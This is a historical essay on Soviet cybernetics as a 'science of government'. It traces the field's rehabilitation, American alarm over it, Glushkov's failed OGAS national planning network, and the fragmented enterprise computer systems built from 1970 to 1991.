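# Soviet cybernetics as a "science of government" and the idea of AI-run planning

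## How cybernetics came to be seen as a science of government, 1948–1965

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. The Soviet press denounced it for several years as a pseudo-science, but from the mid-1950s Soviet scientists took it up, applied it to almost every discipline, and proposed to use it to run the national economy. Later historians build on the account of this reversal by Slava Gerovitch, a historian of science at MIT. His *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) argues that Soviet cybernetics was a social movement as well as an intellectual trend, and that its followers wanted radical reform of both science and society. He had titled a 2000 book chapter "Striving for 'Optimal Control': Soviet Cybernetics as a 'Science of Government'". He used the same phrase in *'Mathematical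 Machines' of the Cold War* (2001), which explains that Soviet scientists won acceptance for cybernetics as a science with a reforming purpose by tying its idea of control to management and government.

The central idea in cybernetics is feedback, which is information about the results of an action used to correct the next action. History News Network's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* gives two everyday examples, a body that sweats or shivers to hold its temperature and a robot vacuum cleaner that turns when it hits a wall. Wiener's model was an anti-aircraft gunner tracking a plane.

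Between 1946 and 1953 Wiener and his colleagues met at ten conferences sponsored by the Macy Foundation. The mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and social scientists in the group pooled their vocabularies. They took homeostasis (the tendency of a body to keep itself in balance) from physiology, feedback from control engineering, and information and noise from communication engineering, then applied each term to people, machines and societies alike. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), an essay for *Baltic Worlds*, Gerovitch calls the result "cyberspeak" and concedes that it was an eclectic mixture. It was attractive because social and engineering problems seemed to have the same solution when described in the same terms, which obscured their differences in kind and scale. Wiener was warier than many of his readers. He saw no homeostasis in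 society, only booms, slumps, dictatorships and wars, and he warned that leaders in both Washington and Moscow might control their populations by manipulating the flow of information.

### Upravlenie and the planned economy

The Russian word *upravlenie* can mean control, management or government. The dictionary OpenRussian lists the meanings of *управле́ние* as the running of an organization, the rule of a territory, the operation of a vehicle, and a government department. A Soviet engineer who defined cybernetics as the science of *upravlenie* was therefore also describing a science of government, whether or not he meant to.

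The political sense of "cybernetics" is also older than Wiener's. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Pre-History of Cybernetics*, the French physicist André-Marie Ampère coined *cybernétique* in the 1830s for the art of governing, drawing on Plato's and Aristotle's comparison of governing to steering a ship. The Polish philosopher Bronisław Trentowski published a book in 1843 on cybernetics as the art of governing a nation. The Soviet Union had its own tradition of scientific governance, or *nauchnoe upravlenie*. *The Unlikely Revolutionaries* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2019) describes how it arose early in the twentieth century, flourished with the revolution, suffered under Stalin in the 1930s and 1940s, and came back in the mid-1950s.

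The Soviet state owned industry and ran it by plan. Officially, Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the national economic plan, the ministry for each branch of industry passed targets down to its enterprises, and the enterprises reported back on what they had produced. In practice, as Rindzevičiūtė points out, the annual and five-year plans came out of informal bargaining among Gosplan, the ministries and the enterprises.

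### The campaign against cybernetics

In January 1950, *Time* magazine put an American computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. That May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, replied with a scornful article on "thinking machines". Gerovitch recounts the episode in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (*Nautilus*, 2015). Agapov had not read Wiener, and what he knew of cybernetics came from the magazine, perhaps mostly from its cover. Among other things, he mocked the use of computers to process economic information, which Soviet scientists would urge on their own government about ten years later.

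Libraries then withdrew Wiener's book. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, who had not read it either, borrowed from Agapov for two attacks, and other critics borrowed from those. Philosophers accused cybernetics of two opposite errors. They called it idealist because Wiener had written that information is neither matter nor energy, and mechanicist because he compared the brain to a machine. In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience".

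Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, knows of no direct evidence that Stalin was involved in the campaign against cybernetics. He treats the campaign as fairly routine anti-Americanism, with little in it about cybernetics itself. If he is right, it is less surprising that the official line could change so soon after Stalin died in 1953.

### Secret computers

While the press jeered, the government was paying for computers. In January 1950 it launched two rival projects by secret decree to build large high-speed machines, one at the Academy of Sciences and one at an industrial ministry. Nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defence took nearly all the computing time. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked on the Academy's machine, the BESM, in the mid-1950s, recalled that the nuclear designers had it by day and the rocket designers by night, and that the rest of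 Soviet science got perhaps five minutes here and half an hour there. In 1955 an Academy commission made up entirely of leading defence scientists recommended that at least a fifth of the time go to unclassified research, but little came of it.

Computer specialists protected themselves by choosing neutral technical terms. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". The Russian editor of "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", by the American engineer Claude Shannon, retitled it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". The specialists left cybernetics to the philosophers and presented the computer as a giant calculator with no bearing on biology or society, a strategy Gerovitch calls "de-ideologization". A few of them wanted computers to do more. At a discussion in 1954, the engineer Nikolai Matiukhin argued that a socialist society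 could and should mechanize its planning with computers. By 1957 he was working on an air-defence network.

### Rehabilitation, 1952–1955

The people who rescued cybernetics came from inside this military world. In 1952 Anatolii Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of a computer design bureau and decided that it was serious science. He convinced his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and they recruited Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician high in the nuclear weapons programme, whose reputation protected them. Revich (2022) writes in *Soviet Cybernetics* that many leading Soviet scientists later learned how computers worked from Kitov's 1956 book, *Electronic Digital Computers*.

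According to Peters's reconstruction, the editors of *Problems of Philosophy*, a journal that continued to print attacks on cybernetics, agreed to take an article if the Party allowed it. Party officials replied that the attitude to cybernetics needed to change, but gradually, and suggested public lectures first. Kitov and Lyapunov lectured through 1953 and 1954. "The Main Features of Cybernetics" finally appeared in August 1955.

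The three authors presented cybernetics as a set of theories about information, electronic computers, and automatic control by feedback. Wiener's basic comparison had been with the servomechanism, a device that corrects its own motion. The Soviet authors used the computer instead, and they said as little as possible about society. Historians differ on how they dealt with Marxist doctrine. According to Gerovitch, they skipped the philosophy altogether and reasoned that cybernetics had to be ideologically correct because it worked. Peters notes that the only line they quoted from Wiener was about information and materialism, and he reads the quotation as an attempt to enlist Wiener as an ally of Soviet philosophy.

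The same issue of the journal carried a second defence, by Ernest Kolman, a Party philosopher with a long record of denouncing mathematicians. Kolman began his history of the field with Ampère, which made it European and about a century old. In a lecture the year before, he had argued that the enemy would hardly pay for institutes and international congresses on cybernetics just to spread bad philosophy, since there were cheaper ways to do that.

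### Why the computer seemed objective

For years, an opponent could win a scientific argument in the Soviet Union by turning it into a political one. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko did this to genetics in 1948, in a speech that Stalin edited. A computer program was harder to politicize because its terms had fixed meanings and it would give a minister the same answer as a student. Gerovitch describes a popular image of the computer as a teller of truth, and a generation that hoped to replace the vague, ideological language of the life and social sciences with a precise one. In the name of precision, banned or marginal subjects came back under new names. Genetics became "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economics became "economic cybernetics".

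This neutrality was partly a recent creation. In the early 1950s, specialists had presented the computer as a machine with no social meaning to protect it from ideological criticism. A few years later, reformers treated its lack of ideology as a reason to trust it with social questions. That inference is weak because, although a computer does arithmetic without bias, people still choose the goal of the calculation and supply the figures.

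Peters suggests that cybernetics appealed to officials because it seemed to promise them full control over information without the violence of Stalin's methods. Scientists who wanted less arbitrary rule and administrators who wanted more effective rule could therefore both support it, and for some years they did not have to settle who would be in charge.

### The economy as a set of control loops

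In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics headed by Aksel' Berg, an engineer and admiral who had run Soviet radar. In October 1961, just before the Twenty-Second Party Congress, the Council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a volume on what computers could do for medicine, transport, industry and much else. In his chapter on cybernetics and the *upravlenie* of the national economy, Kitov described the economy as "a complex cybernetic system" with an enormous number of connected control loops.

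A control loop consists of a target, an action, a measurement of the result, and a correction. For example, Gosplan and the ministry might set a steel mill's output target for the year. The mill produces what it can and reports its output, and the planners compare that with the target and adjust the next allocation of ore or money. The mill's steel is also an input for a tractor factory, which has its own loop, so a shortfall in one place spreads to others. On this view, planning is one very large feedback system, and its failures look like familiar control engineering faults, in which measurements arrive late or the centre cannot process them before conditions change.

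As a remedy, the contributors proposed regional computer centres to collect and process economic data, and eventually a national network to join them. The Kiev computer scientist Viktor Glushkov spent much of his career on this project.

The cybernetic description of the economy leaves out bargaining. Soviet enterprises bargained over their plans and also supplied the figures by which the planners judged them. An engineer would treat the resulting distortions as noise in the channel, but producing them was a large part of a factory manager's job, and a system that removed them would also have removed some of his power.

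The Party Program that the Congress adopted in 1961 listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism, and promised wide use of computers in production, planning, accounting, statistics and management. Nikita Khrushchev, the Party leader, also called for this at the Congress. Newspapers began calling computers "machines of communism". In 1962 Berg declared that computers would solve the problem of "continuous optimal planning and control".

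This was a real change of status, but the Program's promise concerned equipment and left open whether anyone would give up authority to the people who ran that equipment. Gerovitch reports that government officials remained sceptical about a nationwide reform of economic management because computerized decisions threatened the existing hierarchy.

Leading mathematicians disagreed over whether cybernetics rested on information, probabilistic networks, set theory or algebraic logic. About a thousand specialists met in Moscow in June 1962 and settled on a very broad definition, "the purposeful control of complex dynamic systems". The scientist Nikolai Timofeef-Ressovsky even used the word for a mix-up, telling Lyapunov that putting a letter in the wrong envelope was "a complete cybernetics". By the end of the decade, official speech had absorbed much of the field's vocabulary, in a form Gerovitch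 calls CyberNewspeak.

### The alarm in Washington

American analysts took Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics to be actual policy. The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and in August 1961 its senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to use cybernetic control to shape society as a whole.

On 15 October 1962 John J. Ford, head of the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. Ford told them that the Soviet commitment to a cybernetic strategy was a serious threat to the West. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba cut the briefing short. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., President Kennedy's special assistant. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject.

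Schlesinger passed the warning on in a memo to Robert Kennedy on 20 October, during the missile crisis. He wrote that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage, and that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole complexes of Soviet industry by feedback control. He concluded that "we are finished" if the United States kept neglecting the field.

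Peters thinks the missile crisis may have reduced the alarm. Judging by the dates in the *Baltic Worlds* essay, however, the alarm seems to have lasted for at least the first weeks afterward. Schlesinger raised the matter with Kennedy once the crisis had eased, and at the end of November Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to form a panel to compare the American and Soviet efforts.

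Wiesner regarded Wiener as a mentor and thought the idea of a "cybernetics gap" ridiculous. His panel, which included the mathematician John Tukey and the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow, met several times in 1963 and lapsed after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. Arrow had already given his opinion in a letter to the White House economist Walter Heller on 1 November 1962. He judged that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research (the mathematical study of how to run an organization) that American corporations were already doing collectively. The Soviets were gathering huge amounts of economic data, he thought, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. That objection would apply even to a country with all the computers it wanted. Arrow also doubted that computers would stabilize the American economy, and thought they might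 serve merely as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research who took part in the panel's work, recalled in his memoirs that the panel had reported the CIA's document to be "a fairy story". He was writing in 1991, with hindsight, but he pointed out that a finding of real danger would have brought his own field all the money it could use, so the panel had an interest in reaching the opposite verdict. When Wiesner went to see for himself in 1964, the only modern automated plant he could find was one that bottled champagne.

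The CIA continued its warnings in February 1964, when it circulated a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government. CIA analysts were more careful in a report on Soviet artificial intelligence that same year. They wrote that such research would strengthen a monolithic system like the Soviet one if it greatly improved decisions in the economy or in strategic planning. They also stated that they had worked chiefly from open Soviet publications. This probably explains much of the error, because Berg, Kitov and their colleagues used those publications to set out what they hoped would happen.

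Those hopes were far ahead of the available equipment, as shown by the Central Economic Mathematical Institute (CEMI), which the government founded in Moscow in 1963 to work on computerized management of the economy. The table compares three of the CIA's claims with the conditions Gerovitch describes.

| CIA report | Claim | Conditions according to Gerovitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the centre of an automated economic information system, on a chosen site in Moscow | CEMI had a few crowded rooms and no computer; builders finished its own building only in the mid-1970s |
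| 1965 | Satellite computer centres would have regional links by 1967 | CEMI received its first computer in 1967; its first "network" joined two machines |
| 1966 | 350 computer centres might become nodes in the "nervous system" of the Soviet government | Most centres had a single machine and no link to any other |

CEMI's first computer was a Ural-14B, which was slow and unreliable and had too little memory for large-scale data processing. The institute had no building, so it installed the computer in a local high school. It later connected the Ural to a more powerful computer at its Leningrad branch, because the Ural could not run even a few experimental simulations alone. Organizations that had a computer were unwilling to share it with outsiders. In 1968, there were nine computers in all of Lithuania.

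## Glushkov's plan for a national computer network, 1959–1970

In 1939 a Soviet mathematician devised a method that could, in principle, turn figures on resources into the best possible plan. Kenneth Arrow later thought that nobody had worked out how to use the economic data the Soviets were collecting. Anatolii Kitov in 1959 and Viktor Glushkov from 1962 proposed national computer networks to gather the figures and do the calculations. The generals rejected Kitov's network, and the Politburo kept only part of Glushkov's.

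### Optimal planning

Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, developed what is now called linear programming after a plywood trust asked him how to share out its logs among its cutting machines. The method finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all linear, meaning that twice the output is worth twice as much and uses twice the resources. Optimal planning applies the same idea to an economy. Planners state a goal, list the available resources, and choose the plan that best meets the goal with those resources.

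Suppose a region makes x tractors and y ploughs. The planners value a tractor at 3 and a plough at 2, so they want 3x + 2y to be as large as possible. A tractor takes two units of steel and one of labour, and a plough takes one of each. The region has 100 units of steel and 80 of labour:

- Steel: 2x + y ≤ 100
- Labour: x + y ≤ 80

In a problem like this, there is always a best plan at one of the corners of the region, where its limits meet, so it is enough to compare the corners.

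| Plan | Value with tractors at 3 | Value with tractors at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tractors, no ploughs | 150 | 50 |
| 20 tractors, 60 ploughs | 180 | 140 |
| No tractors, 80 ploughs | 160 | 160 |

The best plan is 20 tractors and 60 ploughs, worth 180. With one more unit of steel, the region could make 21 tractors and 59 ploughs, worth 181. With one more unit of labour instead, it could make 19 tractors and 62 ploughs, also worth 181. Each resource therefore has a shadow price of 1, the amount that one more unit of it would add to the plan's total value. At these prices, a tractor uses resources worth 3 and a plough uses resources worth 2, which are the same values the planners give the products themselves. The best plan would not include a product worth less than the steel and labour needed to make it.

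If a factory hides 10 units of steel, the computer finds the best plan for the 90 units reported, which is 10 tractors and 70 ploughs, worth 170. The calculation is correct, but the region's output is worth 10 less than it would have been with all the steel. The manager keeps the hidden steel as a reserve for meeting next year's target.

Or suppose the figures are honest but the planners value a tractor at 1. The best plan is then 80 ploughs and no tractors. This leaves 20 units of steel unused, so the shadow price of steel falls to zero and steel no longer looks scarce. The mathematics cannot determine whether a tractor is worth 3 or 1. The method depends on honest data and on a goal that someone has to choose, and a faster computer does not provide either one.

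### Kitov's letters to Khrushchev

In January 1959 Kitov, the deputy scientific head of a Defence Ministry computer centre, wrote to Khrushchev proposing that the country replace "manual and personal forms of management" with automated systems. He enclosed a brochure in which he had sketched a single state network of computer centres. According to *The Unified State Network of Computing Centers*, an admiring survey of Kitov's publications, the letter sped up computer production but the leadership ignored his main idea.

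Kitov wrote again that autumn, proposing a network that the armed forces and the civilian economy would share. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, Kitov reasoned that military computer centres would have little to process in peacetime, so they could work on economic problems and switch to military ones if war came. He also thought that the country could make up for having fewer computers than the United States by concentrating them in powerful centres with reliable military staff.

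Kitov opened this second letter by attacking the Defence Ministry for its slowness in using computers. A commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky heard him before about two dozen listeners, mostly generals, and rejected the plan. Its stated reason was that military and civilian tasks should not be mixed. Kitov suspected that senior officials were afraid of losing their jobs to computers. Both explanations may be true, and his criticism of the ministry probably hurt his case too. He lost his post and his Party membership.

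Kitov continued to argue for automated management. His 1961 chapter in *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* defines *upravlenie* as obtaining, transmitting and using information. By that definition, a network that gathers and processes a country's economic information is already doing much of the governing. In the early 1960s Kitov became Glushkov's deputy in Moscow for work with the defence industries.

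### Glushkov's design

Glushkov made his name in pure mathematics by solving a generalized form of Hilbert's fifth problem, then moved to computing in 1956. By 1962 he ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. That November Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, took him to see Aleksei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister. Kosygin liked his ideas and had the government set up a commission with Glushkov as chairman.

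Most of what is known about the next eight years comes from recollections that Glushkov dictated to his daughter in hospital in January 1982, in the last weeks of his life. They appear in English in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010). Malinovsky had designed a computer with Glushkov and plainly takes his side. The historian Aleksei Kuteinikov later checked part of the story against declassified archives in a Moscow State University thesis, summarized in *The Project for a Nationwide Automated System of Management of the Soviet Economy* (Kuteinikov, 2011).

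To prepare his plan, Glushkov spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration studying how it worked, sat in on decisions at Gosplan, and in 1963 visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms. The economist Vasily Nemchinov had already suggested building large state computer centres in the main cities, where economists would bring their problems and collect the answers. Glushkov thought this out of date. His institute was already processing data sent to Kiev by a research ship in the Atlantic, and he wanted users to be able to reach the computers from wherever they were.

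The 1964 draft called the system the Unified State Network of Computer Centres. The name OGAS, from the Russian for "nationwide automated system", came into use only in the early 1970s. The draft had three levels:

- Computer centres and data-collection points at enterprises and other organizations formed the lowest level. Glushkov put their number at about 20,000.
- Above them stood the main centres in large industrial cities. He recalled nearly 100 of these in the first draft, and elsewhere spoke of 100 to 200.
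- A head centre in Moscow would run the network and serve the highest government bodies.

In some later accounts, the 20,000 local centres are terminals, which would make the scheme much more modest than the one Glushkov described.

The network's design followed from a 1957 reform, in which Khrushchev abolished most of the central industrial ministries and put industry under regional economic councils. This broke many of the ties between enterprises in different regions. As Kuteinikov reconstructs the plan, a computer centre in each region would collect and process economic data from its enterprises and send the results to Moscow, where the main centre would use them to draw up an optimal plan for the whole country. Fast, wide-band lines would connect the main centres, so that an operator could copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly to one in Moscow. The centres would send each other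 complete messages rather than hold a line open between them.

After an automatic identity check, each user would be able to consult the data bank and get "any piece of information from any point" in the network, as Glushkov put it. This would have upset the usual bargaining over plans, because the network could in principle compare the steel a mill recorded as shipped with the steel a tractor works recorded as received. The comparison would still have depended on what people typed in at both ends.

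Glushkov also wanted electronic money. He hoped it would prevent graft, since payments made through the network would leave a record. Keldysh advised him to drop the idea because it would only stir up controversy. Glushkov dropped it from the plan but sent the Central Committee a separate letter about it, which was discussed several times without result. When the network became public in 1971, Glushkov recalled, a British newspaper article described it as a KGB scheme to track what Soviet citizens thought. The data bank in his recollections held economic records, but with electronic payments the state could also have seen what people bought.

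A new state committee would run the whole system, and ministries would get their own computer systems only in exceptional cases. According to the draft, the system would free up to a million people from accounting, planning and supply work, and they could move into production after retraining. Glushkov had estimated in 1962 that without new methods the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

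### The cost

In the recollections that Malinovsky prints, Glushkov put the cost of OGAS at 20 billion rubles, with 5 billion of it in the first five years. He expected the first stage to pay for itself by its end, and the whole system to earn at least 100 billion over three five-year plans. Some accounts give 100 billion as the cost instead. Kuteinikov gives the cost of the original project as 5 billion, which may be Glushkov's figure for the first five years. A compromise version of 1980 would have cost 40 billion.

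Glushkov told Kosygin that the programme would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined, and would need the same kind of organization and funding. The forecast of earnings is harder to take seriously, because it depended on better information leading to better decisions throughout the economy, and nobody had tested that on anything like this scale.

### The statisticians and the planners

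The commission that examined the draft included Vladimir Starovsky, head of the Central Statistical Administration, which already collected the country's economic figures. The commission cut the whole economic part and left only the network. Glushkov said officials burned the deleted part as top secret and that his institute could not keep a copy.

Starovsky opposed what remained of the plan. He argued that Lenin himself had ordered the creation of the statistical service, that it was managing its tasks well, and that it already gave the state all the information it needed. Glushkov called this demagogy and pointed out that the statistical and planning offices were still using mechanical calculators from 1939. Starovsky was also defending his agency's role as the government's main supplier of figures, which a data bank open to every authorized user would have ended.

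The government sent the project to Starovsky's agency for revision. Glushkov dated the decisive meeting to November 1964, while Kuteinikov puts it in July 1965. The agency's statisticians counted the documents that reached their offices in Arkhangelsk and in Nukus, in Central Asia, multiplied by the number of operations each character needed, and concluded that a computer there would have to perform 2,000 operations a second. Glushkov found the figure laughable, and ordinary Soviet computers were already faster. The estimate covered sorting existing reports but left out the planning calculations that were the purpose of his network.

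Another commission turned down the statisticians' version in 1966, and the job passed to Gosplan. The economic reform of 1965 had already abolished the regional councils on which Glushkov had based his network and brought back dozens of central ministries. Gosplan worked on the project until 1968 and then proposed that each ministry build its own system, on the theory that they would eventually merge. Official documents dropped the word "unified" from the network's name. Glushkov compared the result to *solyanka*, a soup made from whatever is at hand.

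In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, another transcript of the same recordings, Glushkov says that delegation worked well in his institute with two levels of management but not with three or more, because the people in the middle would not give up decisions. Those decisions concerned matters such as the allocation of flats and office space, while his network would have required ministers to give up much more authority.

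### The economists

Nikolai Fedorenko, the director of CEMI, sat on the 1962 commission and helped Glushkov draft the network plan, but CEMI then developed a rival programme, the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy, which relied on shadow prices. The centre would calculate an optimal plan for the most important products and derive prices from it, and enterprises would choose their own output at those prices. In the tractor example, the centre would announce that steel and labour each cost 1 and let the factories decide what to produce. Planners of this school cared most about getting the model and the prices right, and saw a network to collect every enterprise's figures as less urgent. CEMI was also very short of computers, so theoretical work suited it.

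The economists who wanted market reforms opposed the plan's whole direction. They wanted managers to make more decisions themselves, and they feared that a network showing Moscow every figure would help it keep issuing orders. Glushkov named Evsei Liberman, Viktor Belkin and Igor Birman among those who opposed him openly from 1964. Liberman had become famous in 1962 for proposing that the state judge enterprises mainly by their profits. Glushkov complained that the economists had persuaded Kosygin that their reform would cost only the paper the decree was printed on.

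The liberals had a good point about motives. A factory that pays for its steel and keeps part of its profit has a reason not to hoard. The network would have made hiding steel harder without removing the reason to do it. But profit is a useful guide only if prices are sensible. If the state fixes the price of a tractor at 1, a manager seeking profit will make only ploughs, just as the computer did. Their reform therefore needed either real markets, which the leadership would not allow, or calculated prices of the kind CEMI was working on.

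Kosygin chose a limited version of the reform in 1965. It offered quick results for almost no money, while Glushkov was asking for 20 billion rubles and fifteen years.

### The Politburo meeting

By the end of the 1960s Soviet leaders had learned that the United States was about to link computers in several cities through a network called ARPANET, and this news revived the project. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a member of the Politburo, who offered to set up a commission. Glushkov begged him not to, but Kirilenko set one up anyway under the deputy prime minister Vladimir Kirillin, with Glushkov as Kirillin's deputy.

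This time Glushkov concentrated on how to get the system built. He considered the problem "political first and scientific-technological second", and noted that, unlike the heads of the rocket and nuclear programmes, he had nobody in the Politburo to turn to. He therefore proposed a State Committee for the Improvement of Management, with ten to fifteen existing institutes under it. Every member of the commission agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

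CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* dates the Politburo meeting to 1 October 1970. The documents Kuteinikov found place it only between 28 September and 8 October, but Glushkov remembered that Kosygin was away at the funeral of the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, held on 1 October. Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, was also away, in Baku. Mikhail Suslov, the Party's chief ideologist, chaired the meeting in Stalin's former office.

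Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm he had visited near Minsk, where a computer switched on music when a hen laid an egg and turned the lights on and off. Egg production had risen. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering a system for the whole state. Glushkov laughed, and Garbuzov shook a finger at him.

Garbuzov apparently made a more serious argument in private. Glushkov heard two years later that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin that the Party's Central Committee would use the new body to check up on the economic decisions of Kosygin's government. This account is second-hand and comes from a man with a grievance, but it would explain why Kosygin turned against a project he had commissioned. Garbuzov also stood to lose from any new body with authority over economic management, and he would have had to find the money for the project.

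The Politburo adopted a counterproposal that reduced the new committee to a department of the existing State Committee for Science and Technology. The government would build computer centres, but the plan no longer included the economic models meant to use them. Suslov conceded that this might be a mistake, but thought the full scheme too revolutionary to carry out at the time. Glushkov replied that the economy would be in such trouble by the second half of the 1970s that they would have to return to the question.

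A secret decree followed on 8 October. The state agreed to pay for computers and more design work, but refused to create an authority that could make the ministries share their data. Kuteinikov treats the decree as the moment when the leadership returned to the scientists' project after years wasted on revisions by the agencies, while Glushkov thought it would only disfigure OGAS. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames the failure of the Soviet networks on competition among self-interested institutions.

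In November Kirilenko told Glushkov that he was to be Kirillin's first deputy and that Brezhnev had already agreed. Glushkov refused. He said that nobody could build even a simple rocket from that position, let alone a new system of economic administration, and that both of them would get the blame. Kirilenko alternately bullied and coaxed him for an hour before letting him go. The job went to Kirilenko's friend Dmitri Zhimerin, and Glushkov agreed to be scientific supervisor of the project's main institute.

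The proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Party Congress, held in the spring of 1971, contained the first public mention of OGAS. The Congress kept a nationwide system as an eventual aim, but the work it endorsed was building separate computer systems for enterprises and ministries.

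## What Soviet computerization produced, 1970–1991

From 1971 to 1985 the Soviet state set aside 20 to 22 billion rubles for automated management systems, about as much as Viktor Glushkov had wanted for his whole national network over fifteen years. The money went into thousands of separate systems, known by the Russian abbreviation ASU. Each served a single enterprise, ministry or other body, and few could exchange data directly with the others.

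The spending figures come from the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor compiled mainly from Soviet publications. In *Technology and Decision Making* (1980), William Conyngham described OGAS, Glushkov's network, as "the technological variant of reform" and a successor to the failed economic reform of 1965. Computers seemed to offer better management without another argument about profits and prices.

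### What the state built

Official statistics recorded 8,662 computerized systems by the end of 1985. Of these, 4,651 controlled industrial processes and 3,672 handled management work, mostly in enterprises. The other 339 apparently belonged to ministries and central agencies.

The CIA's contractor concluded that 8.4% of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises had a management system. The true share must have been lower, because the 3,672 systems counted included some that served territorial organizations. The contractor also suspected that some of the systems barely worked. But about a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had one, so the systems covered more than 8.4% of the country's output. William McHenry, who had written a doctoral dissertation on these systems, estimated that 3,300 enterprises, or 7.5%, had a mainframe in 1984, as CNN Money (1985) reported.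 The two estimates are not independent, because the contractor relied heavily on McHenry's work.

Equipment was an obstacle, but the CIA's contractor judged that the economic system had done more to hold the programme back. The most common mainframes broke down about once a week. Rules limited data transmission on ordinary telephone lines to nine minutes an hour, and those lines could garble one character in a thousand. By the mid-1980s, however, users no longer named equipment as their main complaint. In the early 1980s, enterprises installed about 180 management systems and 520 process-control systems a year. Part of the reason for the difference may be that process-control systems, which measure things such as furnace temperature, reveal little about a manager's hidden reserves.

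### How ministries and managers kept control of their data

Soviet ministries did not want to share information or decisions, so each built a system that was incompatible with the others, as Gerovitch recounts in *Nautilus*. A ministry that owned its system could link its factories only to its own computer, send Gosplan finished reports and keep the underlying records. Gosplan would see how much steel one ministry claimed to have shipped and another claimed to have received, but it could not trace the difference to a particular mill or factory. This incompatibility could have arisen without planning, since in the early 1980s most large computer centres already had two or three types of mainframe, at least two operating systems and several database programs.

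The Central Statistical Administration, which had fought Glushkov's plan in the 1960s, tried to gather data through shared computer centres. Planners in the early 1970s wanted 200 of these by 1990, to serve 600,000 organizations. The statisticians and other agencies opened probably about 17 in the first half of the 1980s. The designers had expected each centre to have 1,000 to 1,500 regular subscribers, but each had about 30. Equipment accounts for some of the shortfall, since a similar centre in East Germany, with seven mainframes, served 236 users. Soviet enterprises also had reason to stay away, because the statisticians could read whatever a factory stored on the statisticians' computers.

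Computers made it harder for factory managers to keep hidden reserves of materials. Suppose a tractor takes two tonnes of steel and the manager records 2.2, so that a plan for 1,000 tractors brings in 200 spare tonnes. On paper, only the supply department uses that figure, but in a shared database the accounting program uses it too, and reports that all 2,200 tonnes went into tractors while 200 are still in the warehouse. The manager could leave the true figure in the database and alter only the printed request, but then the request would not match the records. He also could not blame the false figure on an arithmetic mistake, as managers who kept records on paper sometimes could.

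Managers also had to hide that they paid workers who stood idle for lack of supplies, and that they sometimes counted next month's output toward this month's target. A fully linked system with sensors on the shop floor would have left a director "naked before his critics", in the contractor's words. Enterprises therefore kept separate files for each department, typed in data from paper forms, and had the computer print the same lists that clerks had drawn up before, which saved some labour but exposed very little.

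Accurate figures did not always help a factory either. The Barnaul Radio Factory had one of the most publicized systems in the country, but its ministry kept cutting its requests for supplies even when accurate computer reports supported them. But if the ministry had started to trust computer printouts, every factory would have been free to inflate its figures.

### What the systems did

In the 1970s, accounting made up 40 to 50% of the calculations in enterprise systems, and planning made up most of the rest. Some of this work was useful. At one large Moscow factory, the annual plan consisted of more than 8,000 documents. Drawing up such a plan by hand could take six months and recalculating it another three or four, so a factory could hardly keep up when the ministry changed its targets.

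Optimal planning, which had inspired much of the programme, remained rare. Of 22 optimization models for the construction industry, only two had been used in practice a decade later. One institute worked out how to make pipes with less metal, but the change worsened the factories' economic indicators, Gosplan rejected the plan, and customers did not get the mix of pipes they needed. The fishing ministry had more success by letting trawler captains choose plans that were 3 to 4% better than the traditional ones, though 7 to 8% worse than the computer's best.

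Even a good computer system could not control deliveries from outside the factory. The L'vov television plant could calculate its need for parts to the minute, but its suppliers' deliveries were planned only to within three or four months, and the plant lost almost as much working time as before. Some enterprises reported large gains, including a 7% rise in output at Barnaul. The CIA's contractor gave little weight to most such claims, because they rested on formal calculations of "economic effectiveness" that were unreliable at best and sometimes deliberately distorted.

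The state also judged computer centres by a poor measure, the number of hours a day their machines ran. In 1986 the head of the new State Committee for Computing and Informatics admitted that the main series of mainframes ran 11 hours each working day but did useful calculations for only three or four of those hours.

### The count of documents

According to Gerovitch's *Nautilus* essay, the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. He presents this 200-fold rise as a result of computerization from above. He does not say what counts as a document or give a source for either number.

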